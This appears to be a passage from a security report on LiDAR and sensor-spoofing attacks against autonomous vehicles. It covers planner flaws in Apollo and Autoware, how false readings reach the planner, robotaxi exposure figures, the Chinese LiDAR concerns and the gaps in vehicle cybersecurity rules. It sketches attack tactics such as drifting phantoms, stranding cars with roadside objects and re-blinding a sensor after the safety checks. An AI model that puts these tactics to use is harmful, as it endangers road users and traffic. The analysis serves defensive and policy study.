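Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched the planning software of Apollo and Autoware for situations in which harmless objects keep a car from driving as planned. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In one, Apollo adds a margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary object beside the lane and checks whether the car still fits. If there are cardboard boxes at both edges of a lane 2.8 metres wide, the software calculates that 2 metres remain. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres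 wide, so the software treats the empty lane as blocked.

Attacks on the sensor can have the same effect. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes single tests on a tactical autonomous vehicle with cameras and a LiDAR that contained hidden malware. A signal from about 30 metres away activated the malware. In one test, the LiDAR went into an error state and the vehicle made an emergency stop. In another, false points made the vehicle abort its mission. Planting malware is outside the set of attacks considered here, but Jin and colleagues' radio attack can also shut down a LiDAR without touching it.

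Anybody can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and on a quiet street it is hard to dispute that a stranded car is better than a dead pedestrian. Elsewhere, a stationary car can do harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, one stopped in the path of an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting.

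Fast roads are worse, because the stop itself can cause a crash, a risk that *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes. If a car at 100 kilometres an hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a lorry behind it that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 needs a gap of 50 metres to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 3 instead, a gap of 4 metres is enough, but the car then takes 129 metres to stop. Gentle braking therefore reduces the risk from behind, but it is safe only if the car starts braking far enough from anything that may be in front.

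### Which scenes share a safe output

Whether stopping solves the problem depends on speed, distance and traffic. The table uses the same braking figures.

| Speed and reading | Scenes that could explain it | Action that is safe in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h, gap in the scan 15 m ahead | Pedestrian or empty lane | Gentle braking, at about 1 m/s² |
| 60 km/h, gap 20 m ahead, nobody behind | Pedestrian or empty lane | Full braking, with no time to confirm |
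| 60 km/h, gap 20 m ahead, lorry 10 m behind | Pedestrian or empty lane | None within the lane |
| 100 km/h, shape of a car 60 m ahead, lorry 20 m behind | Stationary car or phantom | None within the lane; perhaps a lane change, if the next lane is certainly free |
| 100 km/h, LiDAR blinded, other sensors working | Any scene that fits the other sensors | Often a gradual stop on the hard shoulder, if those sensors show that it is free |
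| 60 km/h, scan of a normal empty road | Empty lane, or a pedestrian behind false road points | None at that speed, if no other sensor detects the pedestrian |

In the last case the car detects no sign of a problem, so being able to stop doesn't help. In the others, the outcome depends largely on how fast the car was going before the attack began. A car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can reliably check will usually still have a safe option, but driving that slowly on a motorway may itself be dangerous.

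The car also needs reliable data about the traffic behind it. An attacker who hides a pedestrian in front and adds a phantom lorry close behind gives the car a false reason not to brake.

Under the European rules that Kröger and Brettin describe, a car that has stopped safely may set off again only once its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An attacker can switch off the laser during those checks and switch it on again when the car is back at speed.

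## What is at stake on public roads

Most published attacks stop at fooling the sensor or the detector. A false reading can hurt someone only if it gets through sensor fusion, tracking and planning and changes how the car drives. The danger to the public also depends on how many such cars are on the road and whether anyone wants to attack them.

### From a false reading to harm

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, another *SoK*, covers 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Qingzhao Zhang, Shaocheng Luo and colleagues released it in September 2025 and have since revised it. For each of 34 kinds of attack, they drew a graph that leads from the attack, through errors in the software, to a physical result such as a collision. Many of the links hold only under certain conditions. For example, a pedestrian missing from the LiDAR's detections also goes missing from the car's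 list of objects only if the LiDAR dominates sensor fusion.

The graphs rest on expert judgement. Two researchers drew each one separately, then settled their differences. Fifteen other specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how they represented uncertainty. A graph can show that an attacker could cause a crash, but not how likely the attacker is to succeed.

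Sensor fusion blocks many attacks on a single sensor. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang and Luo's *SoK*, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that combine sensors. The other 55 may work on a component, but nobody has shown that they work on a car that compares its LiDAR with its cameras.

Brief errors also tend not to affect the planner, because a tracker keeps an object on its list for a while after the last detection. Suppose the tracker drops an object after half a second without a detection, which is five scans. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 96 per cent of scans, and the scans are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.96⁵, or 82 per cent. At 87 per cent per scan the chance is 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent per scan it is only 3 per cent. Sato and colleagues measured all three per-scan rates on the road at 20 to 40 metres, the highest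 on a sensor without fingerprinting and the other two on a sensor with it. An attacker can avoid the problem by starting before the car first detects the pedestrian, because the tracker then has no earlier detection to rely on.

To cause a collision, the hidden object also has to be close and in the car's path. Sato and colleagues' Autoware vehicle did crash, though only at 5 kilometres an hour. An attacker may not need to hide anything. Some attacks feed the detector data that take longer to process, which can cause a delay of more than 8 seconds. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second for BEVFusion, a detector that combines LiDAR and cameras, it missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in that time. In another experiment, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car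 and treated the motorcycle as a new object, and the prediction module then had too little history to predict its path. Both experiments altered recorded data, so they don't show whether anyone could cause these errors from the roadside.

An attacker can cause needless braking with a phantom close ahead, but that is where phantoms are hardest to forge. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors. An attacker can also use a more distant phantom to mislead the prediction module. For example, a phantom car that keeps pace 30 metres ahead in the next lane gives the self-driving car no reason to brake. If the attacker moves the phantom 10 centimetres towards the car's lane with each scan, it drifts at 1 metre a second, and a module that predicts three seconds ahead places it in that lane. The planner may then brake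 hard while the phantom is still in the next lane.

The phantom has to last for many scans and move smoothly, and the driving software may still ignore it. Apollo smooths the tracks of objects before it predicts their movement, and it may make no prediction for slow objects. It uses its neural prediction network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. In an earlier attack, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that the self-driving car predicted it would pull out and braked. Zhang and Luo's *SoK* points out that Apollo would not have made a prediction for a parked car.

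An attacker needs less precision to block traffic, because a phantom that keeps a car waiting at a junction doesn't have to resemble a particular vehicle, as long as it stays. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest, without having tested either idea, that an attacker could put phantoms beside the road to exploit planning flaws like those that Wan and colleagues found, or alternate between attacks to hold a car at a junction indefinitely.

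An error in the car's own position can spread the furthest, because the car uses that position to place everything else on its map. If the corrupted source dominates localisation for long enough, the car can drift out of its lane or off the road. Attacks on satellite navigation often begin with a small error and increase it gradually, so that the Kalman filter keeps accepting the signal. In a third software experiment, shifting the car's estimated position by less than a metre made the prediction module wrongly expect another vehicle to accelerate towards the car, although detection and tracking were working correctly.

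This *SoK* does not cover thermal cameras, and it deals only with software built from separate modules. Some companies instead train a single network to go from sensor data to steering, and errors may spread differently through such a network.

### How many cars are exposed

Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the rides are in California. State figures reported by Hubbard show 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026 (about 357,000 a week), the most Waymo has recorded in the state.

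Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 3 such crashes.

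The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo did worse than human drivers.

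Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which means many of these miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026).

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them had entered a construction closure on 5 November and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in these incidents. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, and the pause is still in effect. This reduces exposure where it matters most, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour often has no manoeuvre that is safe both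 with and without an obstacle ahead.

LiDAR is spreading to privately owned cars. Begeek's *Le lidar chinois s’impose dans l’automobile américaine, mais à quel prix ?* (2026) reports that a sensor could cost 75,000 dollars ten years ago, while some now cost a few hundred. The American carmaker Rivian reportedly plans a version of its R2 with LiDAR built into the roof.

### No known attack so far

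No published account appears to describe a malicious attack on the LiDAR, radar or thermal camera of a car on a public road. People have interfered with robotaxis by simpler means. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and Fortune reported in August 2026 that a prankster there had arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same street.

An attack on a sensor could have gone unrecorded. It leaves no mark on the car, and a pedestrian missing from a point cloud looks much the same whether the cause was a laser or a very dark coat. An investigator would need the raw sensor data, and a reason to examine them, to tell the difference. But attackers can't have hurt many people this way, even if they caused every crash with serious injuries, because Waymo's figures imply only about three such crashes in 271 million miles. The figures don't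 show how many attacks could have caused only a hard stop or a delay.

### How large the risk is

People who think the risk is small can point out that attackers have easier options. Someone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, or try to make it crash by putting a real obstacle in its way at the last moment, without months of work with a laser. A spoofing laser also has to stay aimed at a small sensor on a moving car, weather can weaken the beam, and the attacker rarely knows exactly which sensors and software the car uses. Even if an attack fools the detector, the rest of the driving system can keep it from affecting the car, as Apollo's rule about parked cars would.

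It would also take many attacks to cancel out the cars' benefits. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June, raising their total from over 220 million, according to Quartz, to 271 million. At the reduction in crashes the company reports, they would have avoided about ten crashes with serious injuries in that time. Attackers would have to cause about ten such crashes every quarter to make the cars as dangerous as human drivers.

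On the other side, attacks have improved quickly. UCI News' *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024) reported that lasers could cause unsafe braking or collisions, but nobody had yet shown this at normal driving speed. A year later, Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. Attackers can also inject far more false points than they could in 2020. A laser also has an advantage over a traffic cone because an attacker can use it repeatedly without anyone noticing the attack.

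Robotaxis also share weaknesses, because thousands of them use the same sensors and software. Human drivers differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. The three Waymos that entered the same closure on 5 November made a kind of mistake that the company had tried to correct after similar incidents in May.

A shared weakness is more serious if an attacker can exploit it in many cars at once. A roadside laser can't do that, because it has to follow one sensor at a time from perhaps 100 metres away. But the same method works again on the next car, and other people can copy it. A serious campaign would therefore most likely be a series of incidents at a few places, after which the company or a regulator suspends the service. That would limit injuries, but a few people with lasers would have stopped half a million rides a week. Disruption on that scale seems a more realistic danger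 at present than a large number of deaths.

### Chinese LiDAR and failures across a fleet

A fault inside the sensors could affect a whole fleet at once. Begeek reports that in early 2024, autonomous vehicles with LiDARs from the Chinese company Hesai stopped working for a full day because of a software error involving 29 February.

American officials worry that someone could cause such a failure on purpose. In August 2026 TechCrunch, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory was testing Chinese LiDARs for security flaws. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* (2026), which summarises that report, one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry are paying for the work. Their names are not public, and the laboratory declined to discuss the project. General Motors,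 Ford, Rivian, Uber and several other companies said they knew nothing about it.

Omer Keilaf runs Innoviz, a LiDAR maker that would gain from a ban on Chinese sensors. He warns that somebody could disable those sensors on a large scale, or use them to send detailed maps of their surroundings abroad. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has argued that a LiDAR's processors could hide malicious code, according to CarSifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report*. TechCrunch noted that the widespread disabling of Chinese LiDAR remains only a concern.

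American policy has so far focused on who makes the sensor. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) asked three departments to consider blacklisting Chinese LiDAR companies. The Defense Department has since put Hesai and its competitor RoboSense on a list that limits their access to military contracts. Section 164 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which restricts the military's use of foreign LiDAR, took effect on 30 June 2026 (sUAS News, *Section 164 Is Here*, 2026). Carmakers may still buy Chinese LiDAR because the Commerce Department's 2025 ban on Chinese connectivity hardware in passenger cars leaves out driving sensors, including LiDAR. At least two bills in Congress would ban Chinese LiDAR.

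Hidden code is a form of tampering, which is outside the attack set considered here, and removing it would not stop a LiDAR from accepting false light. A ban might even make some cars easier to spoof, depending on which sensors replaced the Chinese ones. Hesai's XT32 uses pulse fingerprinting, while the American Velodyne VLP-32c fires at predictable times.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules and standards for cars requires a manufacturer to prove that adversarial inputs can't lead to an unsafe output. The nearest binding rule is UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, in force since 2021. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States is not a party to the agreement behind it. The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures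 against them, and watch for attacks after the cars are sold.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that the assessment has to cover. One is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and the listed countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Someone with a laser at the roadside doesn't need such access. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, so it can hardly ignore published spoofing attacks, but it can conclude that they are too unlikely to need further protection.

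ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, describes how to make that judgement. Manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with Regulation 155. Under the standard, they rate how much harm an attack would do and how feasible it is. One method of rating feasibility adds up points for the difficulties an attacker faces, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. The table applies the standard's example values to laser spoofing. The category in each row is a rough estimate, first for a team that develops the attack and then for someone who follows published instructions.

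| Difficulty | Team that develops the attack | Someone who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-built: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 36 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low (25 or more) | High (13 or less) |

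A weakness in a car goes from the lowest feasibility rating to the highest once somebody publishes instructions for exploiting it and suitable parts are on sale, even though the car hasn't changed. A manufacturer that accepted the risk when it designed the car would have to reconsider after selling thousands, and a LiDAR is harder to change than software.

Most of this problem falls under the cybersecurity standards rather than the safety standards. ISO 21448, for example, explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It includes robustness among the properties developers should consider, but does not set a minimum level of resistance to attack for detectors. It is also a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

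UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, says cyberattacks must not impair the system's effectiveness. Manufacturers demonstrate this through a risk assessment, by complying with Regulation 155, rather than by proving that their defences are complete. The UN's forum for vehicle rules had planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. Under the drafts, manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, but could choose their own defences.

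The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls "adversarial examples". These requirements don't apply directly to cars, because cars remain under the EU's existing rules for approving vehicles. The European Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

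In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal safety standards contain no cybersecurity requirement. Non-binding guidance issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in 2022 advises manufacturers to consider jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, as well as attempts to trigger false detections in machine-learning systems. State regulators can act quickly once they see a danger, as California did six days after the three Waymos entered the closure.

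The federal agency can also order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been injured. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although nobody was known to have attacked a customer's car. A software update fixed the Jeeps, but a LiDAR that can't recognise its own light might have to be replaced.
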